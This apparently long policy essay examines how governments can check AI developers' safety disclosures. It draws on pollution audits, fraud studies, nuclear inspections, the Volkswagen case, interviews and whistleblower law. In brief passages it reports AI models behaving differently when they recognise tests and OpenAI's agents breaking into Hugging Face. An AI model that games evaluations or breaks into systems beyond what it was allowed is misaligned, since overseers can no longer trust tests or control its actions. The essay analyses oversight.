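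Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear the Board's penalties. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

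The experiment can't show which of the new rules did the most good, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package. The sample was too small to test each rule on a separate random group. The rules also reinforce one another. A better-paid auditor can still invent numbers if nobody repeats the measurements, and even when someone does, a reputation for leniency remains valuable if plants still choose their auditors. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the timing was not random, so something else might have changed at the same moment.

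The researchers could rule out that the new scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract faces much the same temptation as a Gujarati auditor did under the old rules, even if its staff are honest.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if plants or auditors learned to collude with the people who check them. Still, the results convinced the state to change its system. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random since 2015, and neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

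### Who finds corporate fraud

The colleges in Gujarat knew which chimneys to measure, but corporate fraud is harder to find because nobody knows in advance which company is lying, or about what. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who discovers it. From 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004, they kept only substantial cases against companies with more than $750 million in assets, which left 216 alleged frauds. Most such suits end in a settlement without an admission of guilt, so the sample may include some gross negligence and honest mistakes.

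For each of the 216 cases, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, although the press had called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152.

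| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the two parties with a legal duty to look for such fraud, together made less than a fifth of the discoveries. Employees and industry regulators had an advantage because they came across the evidence while doing other work. An industry regulator might, for example, find financial misconduct during an unrelated inspection. Journalists mattered most in the largest scandals. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%.

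Rewards and fear of the consequences also influenced who came forward. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, and such fraud is especially common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in all others. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came to light in some other way.

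The table includes only frauds that were discovered, so it is weak evidence of how likely any one group is to notice a fraud. Employees may have known about hundreds of others and kept quiet, and types of fraud that nobody ever detects are missing from the data. An official therefore can't take the 17% as the chance that an employee will report a false disclosure.

In a later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud goes undetected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies, and after the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and short sellers began examining all of its former clients closely. Earlier research and their own comparison suggested that these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If that is right, any difference in the number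 of old frauds that came to light reflects the closer scrutiny.

Suppose investigators exposed old frauds at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then have caught at most a third of the frauds that existed. The true share could be lower, because even the closer scrutiny may have missed some. The study's best estimate from the real data is also a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Even where shareholders, journalists and regulators all have reasons to look, most frauds seem to go undetected in normal times. Fewer people could notice if an AI developer left a dangerous test result out of a confidential report.

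### North Korea's nuclear declaration

Nuclear safeguards are a long-established system for checking declarations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the inspectors' task in North Korea as verifying the "correctness" of its declaration and assessing its "completeness", the same two tests that apply to an AI developer's disclosure.

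In its declaration of 4 May 1992, North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They sampled this plutonium and the liquid waste that North Korea said came from the same operation. If the declaration were true, the two would match each other and fit the declared history of the fuel in the reactor. By July the Agency had found that they did not. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), its analyses showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times and therefore had more than it had declared. The samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

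The United States then gave the Agency satellite images of two structures missing from the declaration. They looked like nuclear waste stores, and someone had planted trees and added other camouflage to hide their purpose. Waste from these stores could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. In September 1992, North Korea let officials see part of one structure, a building under military control that appeared to have one storey. The Agency later learned that it also had an underground level.

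North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had no right to rely on information from another country. The Agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. This was a strong answer because the two kinds of evidence had separate origins. North Korea could have dismissed the images as American propaganda if the Agency had not had its own samples, and the inspectors needed the images to know where to look for the missing waste.

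On 9 February 1993 the Agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond routine visits. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Agency's board found that the country had broken its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which only invited North Korea to comply. In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that made it almost impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the nuclear programme but put off inspection of the two sites for at least five years. As Fischer describes it, the United States decided it could accept uncertainty about the plutonium already made as long as North Korea stopped making more.

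Cross-checking thus exposed a false declaration within about two months, but it did not establish the truth. The Agency had done worse in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and that failure led it to change its methods for the better. A first-hand account published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, suggests that North Korea had not realised how much the Agency's sampling and analysis had improved.

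### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The case against Volkswagen began by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, so it commissioned tests of diesels sold under the stricter American rules. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project's award was about $69,000. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three cars in 2013 and drove them around California. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

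One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, which showed that a diesel car could meet it in most ordinary driving. Yet both Volkswagens passed when the researchers ran the standard test in a California government laboratory, which ruled out the simplest innocent explanation, a broken exhaust system.

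Manufacturers had to test some cars after sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year. Neither programme found a problem, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. Both failed because Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from clues such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. Many laboratories could have run the same test and obtained the same misleading result.

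The university submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault, and in December it announced a voluntary recall. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found little improvement. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Company engineers admitted to the deception on 3 September 2015, according to CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre. A cheap experiment had revealed the discrepancy, but establishing the cause took almost 16 months and a threat to the company's sales.

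### "Curveball" and Iraq's mobile laboratories

Apparent confirmation made a false claim about Iraqi weapons more convincing. An Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories on lorries. The officers, who knew the engineer as Curveball, passed the account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. By September 2001 the agency had circulated almost 100 reports based on Curveball's word alone. Germany would not let American intelligence officers question Curveball, and only one American official met the engineer before the war.

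On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that three other sources supported the engineer's account. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that support very weak. One of the three was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had issued a warning but had not withdrawn the major's report, and analysts kept using it. A second source had made a single report about mobile facilities and contradicted it after the invasion.

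Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account, showing a wall across the route that the lorries supposedly used at one site. Analysts decided that the Iraqis had built the wall to deceive them. United Nations inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found no trace of biological weapons, but the invasion went ahead in March. That May, American intelligence agencies announced that two captured trailers matched Curveball's description. Later investigators concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. They also learned that Curveball had lost the relevant job in 1995, years before some of the events Curveball claimed to have witnessed. In 2011, Curveball publicly admitted to lying.

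Any agency that receives tips about AI companies could repeat these mistakes. An employee might describe a secret model with alarming abilities, and officials who already distrusted the company might treat each failure to find the model as evidence of concealment. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone, and officials took the gaps as a sign of guilt. The rule that a listener should assume the worst about silence therefore has a practical limit, because a developer that lacks records of an old test may be hiding a bad result or may just have kept poor records.

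### Which of these conditions exist for AI?

The successful checks compared a claim with the thing it described. Inspectors analysed North Korea's plutonium and engineers measured Volkswagen's exhaust, while the case for Iraq's mobile laboratories rested mostly on one account that seemed to agree with another. AI makes direct checks easier in some ways. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so two laboratories can test the same system, and they can prove it with a digital fingerprint calculated from the file. Once a company has released a model, testers can also use the public product without asking permission, much as the engineers could drive a car already on sale.

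Like Volkswagen's cars, some AI models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, even if nobody designed them to do so. A government that uses its access only to repeat the developer's tests exactly can catch invented results, but it will reproduce any error this behaviour causes. Governments therefore also need tests that resemble ordinary use and that the developer has not seen.

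Results are harder to interpret for AI because the field lacks stable standards. American law limited a diesel car's emissions in grams per mile, so anyone with the right instrument could measure how far a car exceeded the limit. No comparable unit measures a model's ability to help someone attack a power company. Tests also become too easy as models improve. If a government tester succeeds where the developer reported failure, the developer may have lied or just tested less thoroughly. Developers could reduce this ambiguity by recording the model version, tools, time and number of attempts behind each result. Before trying harder conditions, a second tester could then reproduce the original ones, as the colleges in Gujarat did when they measured the same pollutants at the same outlets.

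Nuclear inspectors have another advantage in judging whether a report is complete. Plutonium does not disappear, and making it leaves waste, so they can compare what went into a plant with what came out and look for a gap. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. An official who knew how many chips a company had and how it said it had used them might notice that the declared training runs accounted for too little of the total. But companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments, and better methods let them train a model of a given ability with less computing power each year. A gap could justify a question about an undeclared model, but officials would learn little from it about what the model could do.

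Governments that want an answer to such a question have more power over a company than the IAEA had over North Korea. They can pass laws, go to court and, where the law allows, stop a sale. Regulators could put pressure on Volkswagen because each new car model needed their approval. SB 53 gives California no such power over AI models. If an outside tester found a serious discrepancy, the developer could attribute it to a difference in testing methods, and the Office of Emergency Services could do little to force a better explanation.

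Outsiders cannot sample models that stay inside the company, and satellite images can show a data centre but not what its computers are running. Until governments gain their own access, evidence that contradicts a developer's account of these models will probably have to come from people who see it through their work, as it did in many of the corporate frauds.

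## What can employees tell the government, and can they do it safely?

Outside testers can discover that a model has an ability its developer denied, but usually only an insider can say whether the developer already knew. Officials need that information to tell weak testing from concealment. It can also decide a legal case, because SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Insiders can also recognize an incomplete report without repeating any experiments, as when an engineer who ran ten series of tests reads a report that covers only nine.

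Employees can also say which version of a model the company tested. Those who kept training the model after its first tests will know if the reported results are out of date, and probably where the company keeps the newer results.

Disagreements inside a company rarely appear in its reports. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer whose scientists disagree about whether a model's safeguards would stop someone from using it to make a biological weapon. The executives side with the less worried group and publish the model's weights. The company could then truthfully report that it had tested the safeguards and judged them sufficient. An official reading this would not learn that some of the company's scientists disagreed, or why.

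Staff often know what to expect from a model before anyone has measured it. Wasil and colleagues note that researchers are often among the first to notice new capabilities and early signs of risk. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of red-team tests, but not anything alarming that an engineer noticed during other work. NVIDIA writes in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that interviews with its engineering teams reveal early warning signs that supplement the numbers from formal evaluations.

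Inside information can reveal what a company's official answer left out, as a dispute between House Democrats and OpenAI shows. On 29 October 2026, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to their letter, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The letter says they gave this warning months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar without mentioning the warning. The lawmakers cite *The New York Times* for the executives' reply, so on that point their letter and the newspaper count as one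 source.

Employees can describe what their company did more reliably than they can predict how dangerous its technology will become. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the City Council had asked Coxon to testify while members considered a package of AI bills. Such testimony may help lawmakers decide how strict a law should be, but officials can't use a judgement about the whole field to confirm or contradict a particular report. To check a disclosure, they need facts tied to a date, a model version or a named document.

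### Asking before anyone complains

If a government waits for employees to come forward, it will hear mainly from those who are unusually brave or angry. Two proposals from 2024 would have had officials approach staff first.

In a comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft reporting rule, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed that the Bureau interview employees of each developer every quarter. Officials would choose the employees from a roster, across several teams, so that the company could not send only its most loyal or best-prepared staff. The interviews would cover the models' capabilities, safety and security concerns, and what the employees expected to happen next.

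Palisade also wanted a channel through which employees could tell the Bureau that their company's report was inaccurate or misleading. Ideally, the channel would be anonymous and the law would forbid retaliation against anyone who used it for a legitimate purpose, but Palisade thought an anonymous channel would be worth having even without legal protection. In each report, the company would have to confirm that it had told its staff about the channel and that its confidentiality agreements did not prevent or discourage them from using it. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS likewise asked for a voluntary channel, open to outside organisations as well as company staff, and warned that quarterly reports could miss a sudden breakthrough.

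Wasil and colleagues suggested monthly interviews at the top three to five developers. Officials would ask about the most impressive capabilities and the most worrying ones for national security, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the company's safety plans and culture. They note that inspectors in nuclear security and aviation already conduct such interviews. A companion paper, *Understanding Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks through Semi-Structured Interviews* (2024), focuses on this method. In a semi-structured interview, the official asks everyone the same core questions so that employees' answers can be compared, but can also follow up on an unexpected answer and learn about something they did not know to ask about.

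Wasil and colleagues also wanted at least one government hotline to have staff who could recognise an AI emergency. An employee might report, for example, that a new model had begun to do most of the company's AI research. Someone who normally handles reports of suspicious packages might not see the danger, or might not know which official to tell. The government could set up a new hotline or add specialists to an existing one, such as the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime.

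The Bureau never finished its rule, but interviews have since shown that people at frontier developers will talk to outsiders about some of these subjects. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, many of them at frontier companies, in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewers promised anonymity. The researchers discussed whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what governments should do, and their views differed widely. Officials should expect more guarded answers, because saying whether an employer has misled the government is much riskier than discussing the future of the field.

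### Comparing the answers

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed all nine series of hacking tests. Officials interview four employees separately and ask each the same questions. The table shows what they might hear.

| Employee's team | Which version did you last work on? | Which hacking tests do you know about? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The March version | The nine series in the report |
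| Training | The May version, which can run its own code | None in any detail |
| Computing | Does not know | Ten bookings of machines for hacking tests |
| Product release | The May version | The nine series, which a manager summarised at a meeting |

None of these employees has accused the company of anything, and the computing engineer may not know that the report lists only nine series. But their answers suggest two possibilities: the company may not have tested the May version, and it may have left a tenth series out of the report. Either omission could have an innocent explanation. The tenth booking, for example, might have been a repeat after a machine crashed. The officials now know which records to request, and the company's answer will be much easier to check than its original statement that the model had failed.

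The answers may also include circular reporting, because the employee who works on product release seems to confirm the evaluator's account but is only repeating a manager's summary.

How often interviews find a gap depends on how officials choose the employees. Suppose 200 people worked on a model and ten of them know about an omitted result. If officials interview 12 of the 200 at random, they have about a 47% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If eight of the ten belong to a 20-person evaluation team, interviewing four members of that team at random raises the chance to about 90%, with a third as many interviews. A useful roster would therefore show each person's team and duties as well as their name.

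These figures assume that everyone who knows about the result will mention it. If each of them has only a 50% chance of mentioning it, the chance of success falls from 90% to about 60% for the evaluation team and from 47% to about 27% for the random selection.

### Coaching, narrow knowledge and fear

A company may have good reasons to prepare its staff for interviews, since employees need to know which subjects are secret and what rights they have, but preparation can also teach them to give the same vague answer. If officials hear the same phrase from four teams, it probably came from the company's lawyers and reveals little about the model. Officials can make coaching harder by giving short notice and asking about particular days or documents. Employees will also find it harder to speak candidly with a company lawyer present, because the lawyer represents the employer and they may not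 want the employer to hear their answers.

Even honest employees may know too little to answer officials' questions. Large developers divide their work and restrict access to their most sensitive results for security reasons. If an engineer has never heard of a biological test, that is weak evidence that no such test took place. Employees may also fill gaps with office rumours, and several teams may repeat the same one. When an employee doesn't know the answer, officials can ask who would and add that person to the next interview list.

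Fear is harder to remedy. Interviews have an advantage over a hotline because officials choose whom to see. An employee interviewed along with 11 colleagues has done nothing to attract suspicion, unlike one who calls a hotline. But the protection disappears if officials use the information carelessly. If only three people knew about the tenth series and an official asks the company about it the next morning, the company has a short list of suspects. Officials could instead ask for the complete log of tests, preferably from every developer at the same time. That would take longer, and in an emergency they might have to choose between protecting a source and acting quickly.

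### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI had a way to keep former employees quiet even though it could no longer dismiss them. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left that year, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but an employee deciding whether to sign could not have counted on keeping theirs.

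In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

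The letter asked companies for four commitments. They would not forbid or punish criticism about risks, and they would support a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly. They would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Finally, they would not retaliate against employees who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. Only the last conflicts directly with a company's interest in secrecy. If a government offered a trustworthy confidential channel, employees would have less reason to go public.

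### What the law protects

SB 53 gave some insiders in California a protected way to report concerns. A developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

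Sayidali and colleagues criticise the high threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer who feared that a model could kill 20 people, but not more than 50, might have no protection on that ground. The other ground is more useful for checking disclosures because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believes that a company has made such a statement can report it without showing that a disaster is likely.

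The larger weakness is that SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented case above, this would probably include the member of the evaluation team but not the computing engineer who remembered the tenth booking. It also excludes contractors, whom developers use for work such as testing models and securing systems. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, so the computing engineer would have some protection if the omission broke the law, and much less if it was dangerous but legal.

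Large developers must also run an anonymous internal process for the same group of employees, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their officers and directors of the reports at least every quarter. This process may fix honest mistakes quickly, but the state does not learn about them through it. Employees' reports to the state go to the Attorney General, while the confidential summaries of internal-use risk go to the Office of Emergency Services. California will notice that an employee's report conflicts with a summary only if the two offices compare what they have received.

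The European Union lets insiders report directly to the regulator that receives developers' reports. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for people who suspect a breach of the AI Act. They can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. However, most leading developers are American, and an engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but might struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

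The United States has no equivalent federal law. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only by government employees. Separate laws protect private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a federal agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee from dismissal.

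Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. It would apply the "substantial and specific danger" test to AI companies, so employees would need only a reasonable belief that such a danger existed, and would not have to identify a broken law to be protected. They could report inside or outside the company, and an arbitration clause in their contract could not take away their right to go to court. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both proposals were still pending in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

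| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| EU, AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors | A breach of the AI Act |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees of AI companies | Substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law |
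| US, defence bill amendment (proposed) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Nearly the same as the proposed Act |

### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently, according to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

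OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

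In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers denied any improper contact with METR and denied telling the news site *The Information* about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said current employees had become afraid to speak.

Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI had given the reason orally, and that it concerned how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Wang said the company's reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email, and that OpenAI had granted access to the account for recruitment work and failed to remove it when asked. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026), says Balesni reported being told that the company had lost trust because of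 too much contact with outside safety organisations. Koch supports AI whistleblowers and also co-wrote the article about Congress, so the two pieces present one side's view and are not independent.

Constantin writes that, according to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct, so this does little to settle the dispute. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers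 who share safety information.

Without OpenAI's evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether this was retaliation, a justified response to a security breach, or some mixture that differed between the three employees. A similar dispute arose in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned product. The company said the executive had discriminated against a male colleague, which the executive denies. Employees who consider contacting the government face the same uncertainty and cannot easily tell which conversations might get them fired. The dismissals may therefore discourage them even if OpenAI's account is true.

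The case also exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects reports to certain public authorities and people within the company, but the contacts in dispute were with evaluators and independent researchers. SB 53 would not protect even a covered safety researcher for telling METR the same facts. If an employer can persuade staff to hand over their phones, a government channel should let employees make contact through a lawyer or in another way that leaves no trace on a personal device.

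### Thirty whistleblowers

Three dismissals at one company are weak evidence of how often whistleblowers suffer. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to record facts about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

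At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases worked for the organisation they reported, and about four in five of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 26 cases, and in at least ten, the whistleblower also appeared to have a grudge. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it.

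Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because Beri and Baker confirmed retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in another three. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half, although at least five people benefited. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 12. A government can reduce this doubt without new legislation by answering tips promptly and publishing figures on what it did with them.

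At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That is quick for fraud or pollution that lasts for years, as the wrongdoing did in most of the 30 cases. It could be too slow for AI, where a developer may train, release and replace a model within a year. Regular interviews would give employees an earlier chance to speak.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who stayed silent or were not believed. It also favours famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because a story with a named hero attracts more attention. The retaliation figure may also be too high, because a dramatic dismissal can make a case famous. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, 43% concern government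 bodies, and none involves an AI developer.

Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous reporting, enough staff to process tips, and advice for employees who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. They also recommend financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Only eight people in the sample seem to have had a financial motive, but few could have claimed an official reward, so the cases are weak evidence of how well rewards work. Beri and Baker rely more on economic theory, experiments and the SEC programme's record, though they concede that experiments conflict on whether money weakens moral motives.

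Rewards calculated this way would be small under current AI laws. California's SB 53 offers none, and if the state paid 30% of the maximum fine, a whistleblower would receive $300,000 for a single violation, compared with the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo risked. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger percentage than the SEC pays unless penalties are high. Protecting shares that employees have already earned might encourage more of them to report than a reward would, and it would cost the government nothing.

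### Mistaken tips, malicious tips and trade secrets

Employees can be wrong. An engineer might see a model complete a dangerous task and not know that colleagues had already shown that the test was faulty. A law that protected only accurate reports would deter honest people who had seen only part of the evidence, so most of the laws and proposals above require only a reasonable belief. Officials can limit the harm from a mistaken tip by asking for a supporting record before they treat the tip as a finding.

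Malicious reports are a more serious worry, especially if the government pays for information. A dismissed employee might falsely claim that a developer hid a test, or a rival might encourage someone to do so. Beri and Baker reply that false reports weaken deterrence only when they lead to penalties, so the effect is small if officials reject nearly all of them. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

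A suspicious motive is a poor reason to reject a tip. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have held a grudge, yet all of their reports succeeded. American agencies made the opposite mistake with Curveball, acting on his detailed account when they had hardly tested it. Officials should care more about whether a tip leads to something they can check than about the source's motive. They can check a claim that the company ran a tenth series on 12 March, but not a claim that it is hiding something terrible, however sincere the source.

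A tip program needs enough staff to sort what it receives. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, some of whom had probably come forward in earlier years. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say that only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips. Each would have to handle at least 500 a year, or about two every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, because only a small number of companies build frontier models. But its staff would need to understand the technology, and people who do are scarce and expensive.

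Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An employee who describes how a company trained its best model could reveal work worth billions of dollars, and leaked details of a new way to make a pathogen could endanger the public. Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like the older whistleblower laws, it does not cover reports about dangers that involve no suspected violation.

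In most cases, officials can check a disclosure without learning how the model works. An employee can give the date of a test, the version number and the name of the report, and leave out the code and the dangerous results. The government can then use its own powers, where it has them, to obtain the report from the company under agreed security rules. This also protects the source, because the report comes from the company. The government still has to guard what it receives. A file of tips about the most dangerous AI models would attract foreign intelligence services, and a leak could expose the developers' secrets and the names of the employees who sent the tips.

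## What can independent evaluators confirm?

An employee can tell officials that a hacking test took place on 12 March and who ran it. But to judge what the result means, officials need people who test AI models for a living, preferably ones who don't work for the developer. Independent evaluators can do this, but their work varies a great deal. Some run tasks on a model for a few weeks, while others only read the company's internal argument that the model is safe. Since October 2026, a few have had desks in a developer's office. When a developer writes that outside experts "reviewed" its findings, officials should ask which of these happened.

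### Testing, repeating and reviewing

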